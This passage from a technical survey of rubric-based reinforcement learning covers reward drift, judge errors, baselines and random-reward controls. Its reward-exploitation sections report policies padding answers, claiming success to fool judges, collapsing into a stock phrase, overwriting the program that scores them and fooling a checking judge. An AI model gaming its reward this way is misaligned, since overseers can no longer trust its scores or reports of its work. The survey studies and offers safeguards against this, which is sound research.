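A frozen rubric writer that still produced four rubrics per prompt also beat the expert rubrics on HealthBench. So part of the trained writer's lead does not come from adapting to the policy. Averaging over four rubrics may explain some of it.

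### Reading and anchoring a run whose reward moves

When the reward changes, the training curve no longer measures progress. Suppose a policy meets one criterion 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. With equal weights, its average reward is 0.55. If the trainer gives the harder criterion three quarters of the weight, the average drops to 0.375, although the policy is the same. Likewise, if the rubric shifts towards easier criteria, the curve can rise even if the policy does not improve.

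Drift is a risk when the policy and the criteria shape each other. *EvoRubrics* includes a version without expert rubrics, in which a rubric earns reward if revised answers score higher on that same rubric. With this version, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on HealthBench, but its FollowBench score fell from 47.8% before training to 34.5%. Fixed expert rubrics caused a similar fall, so changing the criteria wasn't the only possible cause. The full method, which includes the expert rubrics, avoided this fall.

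Even with that anchor, individual criteria can be badly wrong. For a question about dangerous throat swelling, one rubric that the 4-billion-parameter writer produced during training deducts six points if the answer "provides clear instructions on when to seek emergency care immediately". This looks like a sign error. Averaging four rubrics reduces the effect of such mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

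Several safeguards make a dynamic reward easier to trust:

- Keep a fixed core. If unchanged criteria supply 70% of the reward, the moving part can raise it by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Essential items and any program checks belong in the core.
- Limit each change. POW3R's clipping means that one criterion's factor can never be more than about 2.2 times another's.
- Score every answer in a group with the same version of the rubric. Otherwise the advantages mix differences between answers with differences between versions.
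- Freeze an evaluation rubric before training, never use it as a reward, and apply it to the same held-out prompts at regular intervals, preferably with a different judge. Progress and the choice of checkpoint should rest on these scores.
- Save every version, with the reason for each edit, as Wu and colleagues do. Rescoring a few hundred stored answers from the starting policy with each new version shows how much harder or easier the rubric has become.

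### When each choice makes sense

A fixed reward is better when a program can check the answer, when the run is short, or when the purpose is to compare models, data or optimisers. It also suits most first attempts with a rubric. The AMARIS control suggests a compromise, which is to let the criteria change during a pilot run, inspect and freeze the resulting criteria, and then train again from the starting policy. The second run has better criteria and an interpretable curve.

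Changing the reward within a run is worth trying when the frozen evaluation still shows room for improvement but more and more groups have tied rewards. Reweighting the criteria takes almost no extra work if the stored verdicts show that several still vary, but if none do, the rubric needs new criteria. An adaptive length penalty is reasonable when prompts differ so much in difficulty that no single length limit suits them all.

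The case for dynamic rewards is weakest for the smallest policies. Of these methods, only the two that control answer length, ThinkPrune's staged limits and the adaptive penalty, have results for a policy below 4 billion parameters, and both used a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. Weaker policies are likely to fail more criteria in every rollout, and the trainer can make those criteria informative by splitting them into easier steps before the run starts, but not by reweighting them.

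## Reward that rises while quality does not

The measured reward is $r = q + e$, where $q is the score the trainer meant to give and $e$ is the error. The measured gain from training is the rise in the average $q$ plus the rise in the average $e$. A judge that overrates every answer by 0.1 does not affect the measured gain, because its error is the same before and after training. Reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, happens when the policy learns to write answers with a larger $e$.

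Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known plots of this effect in 2022, using learned preference models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the score from a "gold" model standing in for human judgement peaked and then fell. Researchers have since found the same divergence with rubrics and judges, and have begun to separate errors in the judge's scoring from flaws in the rubric itself.

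### What small policies learn to do

Most of the known exploits are simple enough for a small model:

- Changing the length. Extra sentences are extra chances to meet a criterion. Some judges also accept nothing at all: in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.
- Formatting. If a rubric asks for a disclaimer or a clear structure, boilerplate and headings earn the points.
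- Claiming success. He, Li and colleagues saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the judge.
- Repeating one template. Against a judge that was easily swayed by openings that sound like reasoning, 94% of one policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### A run that rose and then fell

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. They split 402 prompts into 321 for training and 81 for validation, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging all 50 steps cost about $12.

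The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. Answers shortened from 1,158 to 782 tokens by the third pass, so padding can't explain the gain. By the fifth pass they had grown to 1,452 tokens.

The validation score peaked at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Rao and Callison-Burch then had GPT-5.4-mini score new answers sampled from the starting policy and the step-25 checkpoint.

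| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Step 25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Answers meeting every criterion, before and after | 21 and 30 | 25 and 26 |

Under the second judge, the gain was 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from zero on 81 prompts (p = 0.243). The gain of 0.039 under the first judge is probably too high, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked step 25 after seeing the validation scores, as they acknowledge. The smaller gain doesn't prove that the policy exploited Gemini, since the two judges scored different answers.

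The late decline isn't strictly exploitation either, because the policy's score from its own training judge fell too. An unstable optimiser is a more likely cause. Entropy dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 over the run, yet the logged KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeded 0.003. These two figures are hard to reconcile, and the KL curve showed no sign of the decline.

### Errors among the best answers

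Training concentrates the policy on the answers that score highest, so errors there should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Rank the starting policy's answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let $g(s)$ be the true rank of an answer with measured score $s$, and assume that the measured scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained policy's win rate, meaning its chance of beating a random answer from the starting policy, is then

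$$\int_0^1 w(s)\, g(s)\, ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt}$$

The win rate is therefore a weighted average of true ranks, and the weight $w(s)$ grows exponentially with the measured score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of measured scores carries 63% of the total weight, and the bottom tenth carries less than 0.01%. The table applies the formula to judges that rank half of the answers in reverse order.

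| KL coefficient β | No errors | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 75% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When the judge's errors are in the best half, the win rate rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, like the 2022 curves. With a strong penalty the three judges look almost the same, so a short, cautious pilot run may not reveal the problem. If the judge reverses only the best tenth, the win rate tends to 90%, so training still helps, but loses some of the possible gain.

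The model assumes that the measured score depends only on true quality, but a judge may score two equally good answers differently because one contains a favoured phrase. It also describes the end point of training, which small policies often don't reach.

To make rubrics better at separating the best answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collect answers from stronger models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for a difference between the two and rewrites the rubric to capture it. In one medical case, two answers tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric added, among other items, a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

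They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several versions of the rubrics. The table shows the medical results. "Win rate" is against Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. "Accuracy at the top" is how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers from across the training prompts, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
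| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

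These results fit the theory, but accuracy at the top isn't the whole explanation. In the last two rows, the slightly less accurate rubric produced the better policy. By design, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence of improvement.

### Checking the reward against other judges

The most detailed measurements come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored the answers to 300 held-out prompts with the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge credited a criterion it had not credited at the previous check, the team looked at whether all three panel models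 rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits that the panel rejected | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising percentages somewhat overstate the growth of exploitation. When a policy stops improving, genuine new credits become rare, so mistaken ones make up a larger share even if their number stays constant. Other results strengthen the evidence for exploitation. With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was 0.316 at the last checkpoint and still rising. Each setting had only one training run.

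The weak judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit for criteria that were only partly met, for content the answer never stated, or for content that was only related to what the criterion asked for. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel had the full rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues say the likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.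 Their explanation rests on a correlation, and the overall comparison used no human judges. But the result agrees with the drop on physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

The HealthBench gains need checking for the same reason. About 76% of the benchmark's weight also rewards including content, so a longer answer with more errors can still score well.

Planting a known bias in the judge gives a cleaner test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) introduces a testbed for this, in which policies learned to exploit six of eight planted biases after between 68 and 478 steps. They took longer when the bias was less related to the task. A run that shows no reward hacking at step 100 may therefore still develop it later.

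### Remedies that researchers have tested

Yu and colleagues try to reduce the grading mistakes that the policy can exploit. They hide the correct value from the model that extracts the answer, because it might copy that value. For questions about images, they also hide the image from the judge, because the judge might work out the answer itself and credit the policy for it. They give a score of zero to any answer with repetition loops or mixed languages. In their audits, they found fewer false positives on failing answers and no loss of accuracy.

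The evidence on the trained policy is weaker. Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks used for their results. They chose the comparison run's checkpoint the same way, but both scores are probably a little too high, and this could affect a lead of only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

Training the judge on known exploits helps it reject those exploits. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse caused by them. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In another study, replacing the faulty checker with a trusted one at every tenth step let policies that would have stalled keep learning, though slowly. Preventing collapse required the trusted checker at every second step, and even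 then the policies kept using the exploit.

For rubrics, the easiest remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should not do, such as make false claims or include irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to a single rubric. If so, averaging over several rubrics, as *EvoRubrics* does, may reduce it.

### Does small size protect?

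A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes writes by chance. If it writes a phrase once in a million answers, a run of 25,600 rollouts has a 2.5% chance of producing it. If it writes the phrase once in 10,000 answers, the chance is 92%. Results from one study fit this explanation. Only two of eight models learned to overwrite the program that scored them when they had seen no examples of it. After training on data in which 1.2% of the examples did this, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

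Other small models also exploited their rewards. Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, overwrote its evaluator in 99.9% of cases when it could, and solved 1.2% of the programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that such cheating develops most readily when a policy rarely earns reward honestly, as is usually the case for weak policies. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy rewarded by a model that scores reasoning steps fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. At all three sizes, the share of new credits that were mistaken started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

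Projects with small policies often use small judges, which are easier to satisfy. In one study of code generation, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Large judges can also be unreliable, and single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept up to 80.6% of wrong answers on average.

A model's small size probably protects against exploits that take several correct steps, such as finding and rewriting a test file, but it does little to prevent padding, boilerplate or empty answers.

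### A monitoring routine

The trainer sets aside about 300 prompts before the run and, every 25 steps, samples answers to them from the current policy.

1. Plot each criterion separately, or at least group the criteria into those that reward including something and those that reward accuracy or restraint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the first group rose by 14.9 points and the second fell by 2.0, which the total score would have hidden.
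2. Plot the average length, the share of answers at the length limit and the most common opening words. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to read the answers.
3. Plot the KL divergence from the frozen starting policy, after checking that the software measures it from that policy and not from a recent copy. If it climbs while the second judge's score is flat, the policy is changing without improving. A low value doesn't show that the run is healthy.
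4. Score the answers with a judge from another model family, using the rubric. Then have it compare them with the starting policy's answers without the rubric.
5. Read 20 or 30 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. A second judge can't replace this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge that was checking them.
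6. Stop by a rule written down before training. For example, stop if the second judge's score is more than two standard errors below its best at two checks in a row, or if the training reward rises over four checks while the second judge's score doesn't.

If a second judge is too expensive, the policy's own probabilities can provide a rough signal. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the score's peak. Two smooth curves from one run often correlate strongly, so the match in timing is the more convincing result. With the weak judge, training reward was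 highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked.

The number of prompts limits how small a drop a stopping rule can detect. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the standard error of the gain on 81 prompts was about 0.017, so a drop of 0.02 would have looked like noise. With 300 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.009. Once the rule has picked a checkpoint, that checkpoint's gain should be measured on prompts that weren't used to pick it.

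## Comparison runs: what the trained model has to beat

The size of a gain depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the untrained model with a poor prompt, the gain includes everything a better prompt would have achieved. The table lists six comparisons, ordered roughly from least to most compute. Each tests a different explanation for the gain other than the content of the reward.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Explanation it tests |
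|---|---|---|
| Starting policy with its best prompt, template and answer extraction | A few evaluations | The test asked badly or misread the answers |
| Starting policy with worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) | Longer prompts | Training only showed the model what an answer looks like |
| Starting policy with several answers per question, by majority vote or best-of-n | n answers per question | Training only made the model's favourite answers more frequent, or the trained model uses more compute |
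| SFT on the same prompts | Up to that of the RL run | Any training on this material would have helped |
| RL with a format-only reward | A full run | RL taught the format |
| RL with random rewards | Several full runs | The optimiser strengthens existing habits whatever the reward |

### A gain taken apart

Suppose a base model scores 30% on a maths test and 53% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct, well-formatted answers. All the figures in this example are invented.

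| Model (invented figures) | Score | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, first prompt tried | 30% | – |
| Starting policy, good prompt and extraction | 42% | 12 |
| Trained with a format-only reward | 47% | 5 |
| Trained with the full reward | 53% | 6 |

The raw gain is 23 points. Of these, 12 needed no training and 5 came from training with a reward that didn't check answers. Only the other 6, about a quarter of the total, can be credited to the content of the reward. Even 6 may be too high, because if a run with random rewards had reached 49%, the content would account for only 4 points.

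The subtraction is valid only if all the models have the same token limit and number of answers per question, and the trainer chose their prompts with equal care. If only the untrained model gets a carefully chosen prompt, the result understates the gain. Even if the comparison is fair, the 6-point difference could be sampling error.

### Starting scores that were too low

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which reported gains from random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. For each paper, they compared the starting model's reported score with its score in Qwen's own releases or in a standardised evaluation by another group.

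Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained model well below these. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did in the better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary faults in the papers' set-up: the wrong answer format, poor answer extraction, a temperature other than the recommended one, a shorter output limit or no worked examples.

The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a starting accuracy of 49.4%. Graphcore Research's blog summary of the paper gives 64.3% as the better starting figure, about 15 points higher.

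Another of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one example. Baobao Algorithm Notes reports in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* that the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. But Shao and colleagues raised the same model's score from 36.2% to 60.4% without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." If the two set-ups are comparable, that sentence accounts for about 24 of the 38 points gained after training.

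Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and didn't rerun the models, so *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) goes too far in describing the work as an attempted replication. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, though probably by less, because training had already taught them the format. Nobody can tell how much less without the checkpoints or the models' answers. Some of the comparisons also gave worked examples to the untrained model but not to the trained one. Chandak and colleagues accept that this isn't fully fair, but reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting. Their analysis shows that the papers hadn't established their gains, but it doesn't show that there were none.

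Starting scores for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B vary even more. Between the 4.8% and 64.6% on MATH-500 mentioned earlier, Shao and colleagues measured 41.6%.

The problem also occurs outside language models. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. Sixty of those papers under-reported the performance of the numerical methods.

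### What a base model's score measures

A good prompt may not be enough to make the starting score meaningful. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that a base model's output isn't an attempt at a correct answer. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and a wrong answer can be one. For example, a textbook may give a question and a wrong answer, then explain the mistake. A base model that writes "C. The answer is incorrect because..." has continued such a text well, but a grader that extracts only the "C" would mark it wrong.

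Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 7,600 pairs of short arguments. One argument in each pair had this form: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," which "Sam made dinner" validly completes. The other replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the clause that hadn't been repeated, which is right for the first kind and wrong for the second. They were apparently following the same verbal pattern in both.

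This is good evidence that a correct continuation needn't involve logic. But the test included no instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show that further training removes the problem.

Reinforcement learning changes both how often a model attempts the question and how well it does when it tries, and a gain in score can come from either. Suppose a base model attempts 60% of the problems and solves half of those, for a score of 30%. If training makes it attempt every problem and it still solves half, the score rises to 50% with no improvement in mathematics. Few-shot prompting reduces this difference but is an imperfect control, since the model may copy superficial features of the examples, such as how often each answer occurs.

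Chan and colleagues recommend studying reasoning in instruction-tuned models instead. Someone training a base model can't avoid measuring it, and they accept such scores as a convenient way to track a model's development. A fair measurement then describes a model together with its prompt, extractor and compute budget. In practice:

- Choose the prompt and extraction rule for each model on separate problems, trying the same number of options for each, and only then run the test.
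- Report the share of answers that attempt the question, and the accuracy among those, beside the overall score.
- Count wrong answers and refusals separately. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. On a test with no penalty for errors, that raises the score even if most of the new answers are wrong.
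- Give both models the same token limit and number of attempts. The same paper lists unequal budgets among the reasons why many reported gains are not yet well supported.

### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Even a well-measured starting score doesn't show which part of training caused the gain. For that, the trainer needs a run with the same prompts, optimiser and number of steps, but with a reward that contains less information. Shao and colleagues ran a whole series of these with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty:

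- Correct: 1 if the answer matches the reference.
- Majority: 1 if it matches the untrained model's most common answer among 64 samples.
- Incorrect: 1 if it matches a wrong answer. They kept only questions on which the majority answer was wrong and used that answer as the reference.
- Random: 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer.
- Format-only: 1 if the answer contains a non-empty box.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The last column recalculates each gain from the higher starting score of 64.3%.

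| Reward | Gain over 49.4% | Final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Majority | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Format-only | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

The run with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the run with random rewards. This gap is the same whichever starting score is right, because both runs used the same starting model and evaluation, so a control run is a more dependable baseline than a starting score. The format-only run would have been too weak a control here. Using it would have attributed 15.3 points to the content of the reward, about twice as many as using the random run. It makes sense to run both controls and compare the trained model with the higher-scoring one.

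Other model families responded very differently. The OLMo2 models gained substantially only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with incorrect, random and format-only ones. The Llama models improved little or got worse with these weaker rewards. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were generally less likely to benefit from them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, began to benefit from random rewards only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another competition test. A small model may therefore pass this control more easily than a large one. Shao and colleagues advise testing any new reward on several model families, since much of the research had relied on Qwen alone.

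### Clipping and prior habits

It is surprising that random rewards do anything. They are independent of the answers, so the average advantage of every answer is zero, and without clipping the expected gradient is zero as well. Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from the clipping in GRPO. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let the band run from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Above the band, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below the band it does the reverse. The expected update from random rewards is then

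$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[s(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho\right], \qquad s(\rho) = \begin{cases} +1 & \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -1 & \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is half the average absolute advantage. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back into the band, and this affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward pull began, which is impossible. A token at 0.02 meets it at 0.024. On this account, likely tokens gain probability over time, so the model does more of what it already did most.

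For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that habit was writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

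If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the 21.4-point gain. The rest must have another cause, such as less repetition, which Shao and colleagues also observed.

One direct test of code's role was to start responses with a sentence about Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Another was to reward only responses that contained no Python. Under this restriction, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers still worked just as well on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit.

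A prompt that doesn't mention Python could also produce much of the gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same group, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's performance by 19.4%. If that means percentage points, the score would be close to 69%, just below the result of training with random rewards.

The test of clipping is less convincing. Shao and colleagues disabled it in three ways, one in the code and two by changing batch sizes so that clipping never applied. None gave a reliable improvement. But the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and some of the runs with clipping removed in the code reached high accuracy. So clipping isn't necessary for the gain, though it may make it more likely.

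Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, bound the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping mainly lowers entropy, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support part of the earlier account with a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient method, did not. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues also found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse.

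The revised 2026 version of Shao and colleagues' paper keeps the clipping explanation.

### Contaminated test data

A different explanation is that Qwen2.5 saw the test problems during pretraining, and that any further training helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 study of the model's internal mechanisms, proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

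One way to look for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5 reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama. That is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's pretraining text, but it doesn't show that recall caused the gain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026) tests this more directly by training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the base model could do, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

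Results on recent competition problems support the same conclusion. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

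Contamination can't explain everything, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar questions changed, which it couldn't have done from stored answers alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that in some runs, but not most, random rewards produced large gains on newly generated problems. This is compatible with the arithmetic result, because a reward that doesn't give steady improvement can still be followed by an occasional large jump.

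A control run doesn't remove contamination from the comparison, whatever the explanation for Qwen. If correct rewards also help a model recall the test, part of their lead over the control comes from memory. The trainer needs a test set that is newer than the model or newly generated.

### Model strength and identical data

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage. They report gains from random rewards in Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This conflicts with the poor results for Llama in *Spurious Rewards*, but the Llama models may not be comparable, because Chen and colleagues included models distilled from stronger ones.

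If random rewards do less damage to a strong model, that better explains why it might not get much worse than why it would improve. Shao and colleagues had already pointed out that, with random rewards, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether the quality of the answers was enough to explain the difference. It used two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining on general text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a smaller, more carefully selected mix of text, a stage called mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, which then received random rewards. Both checkpoints trained on both sets for 500 updates, with 16 paired runs. The runs in each pair used the same answers, rewards and initial adapter weights.

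The last column, calculated here from the other figures, leaves out the best run in each row.

| Answers from | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

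The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain why the later one gained more from the same set. Something in the model's existing abilities must also matter. The evidence for this is weaker with the earlier checkpoint's answers, where almost the whole difference comes from one run that jumped to 80%. With the later checkpoint's answers, the difference is much more consistent, but the later checkpoint was training on its own text and the earlier one on unfamiliar text, which may have given the later one an advantage.

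The prompt also matters, as the paper's random-token runs on Qwen2.5-7B suggested. An OLMo-2 checkpoint from later in mid-training started at 20.5%. It reached 68.5% in the best of 32 random-token runs with a maths instruction, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without one.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The low starting score accounts for up to 15 of the 21.4 points gained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and prior habits and contamination can both contribute to the rest. Clipping has the weakest support as a main cause. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well the model already matches the task.

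One random-reward run is a poor control, since such runs can end almost anywhere. The random rewards should also produce about as many updates as the real rewards, and of similar size. A coin toss gives nearly every group of 16 answers a mix of rewards, while real rewards may be identical within many groups, which then provide no learning signal. Shuffling the real rewards within each group avoids this mismatch, because it keeps the group's spread and removes only the information about which answer earned which reward.

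### Fine-tuning and voting on the same budget

Even if a reward is informative, reinforcement learning may not be the best way to use it. Rejection sampling uses the same prompts and checker, but the trainer samples answers from the starting policy, keeps those the checker accepts, and runs SFT on them. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't push the model away from wrong answers or train on new answers from the improved policy. If reinforcement learning does better, that suggests at least one of these helped.

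A rejection sampling baseline should use as many sampled answers as the reinforcement learning run. If each step in Shao and colleagues' runs used one batch of 64 prompts with 16 answers each, 300 steps produced about 307,000 answers, so rejection sampling with four answers per prompt would not be a fair comparison. SFT on solutions from people or a stronger model is also worth running, but it tests something different because it adds knowledge that the reward doesn't contain. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues' comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning shows that SFT, the simpler method, can perform better.

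Majority voting tests whether training did more than make the model's most common answer more common. The starting policy writes several answers to each test question, and the most frequent final answer counts as its response. The trainer matches compute by tokens, so if the trained model writes 2,000 tokens per answer and the starting policy writes 500, the starting policy gets four answers for each one from the trained model. This comparison matters because in Shao and colleagues' experiment, a model rewarded for matching the untrained model's majority answers ended only 2 points below one rewarded for matching the correct answers.

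When answers can't be compared for equality, as in advice or essays, best-of-n replaces voting. A judge scores n answers from the starting policy, and the highest-scoring one is kept. The judge can see the reference answer only if it would also be available in use. Using the reference to pick a correct answer gives pass@n, and a deployed model couldn't pick answers that way. A different judge should then grade the chosen answers, because picking the highest score favors answers that the first judge overrates.

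Even if voting matches the trained model's accuracy, training may still take less compute over time. Voting over 16 answers requires 15 more answers per question than answering once. If all answers are equally long, the 307,000 answers generated in training match the extra answers needed to vote on about 20,500 questions. Weight updates also take compute, so the model must answer more questions than that before training uses less compute than voting.

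## Reading a gain: noise, breadth and what small size changes

A trained model can beat a well-chosen comparison run by luck. The questions in a test are a sample of those someone could have asked, and other questions of the same kind would have given a different score. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and it answers each of $n$ questions once, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

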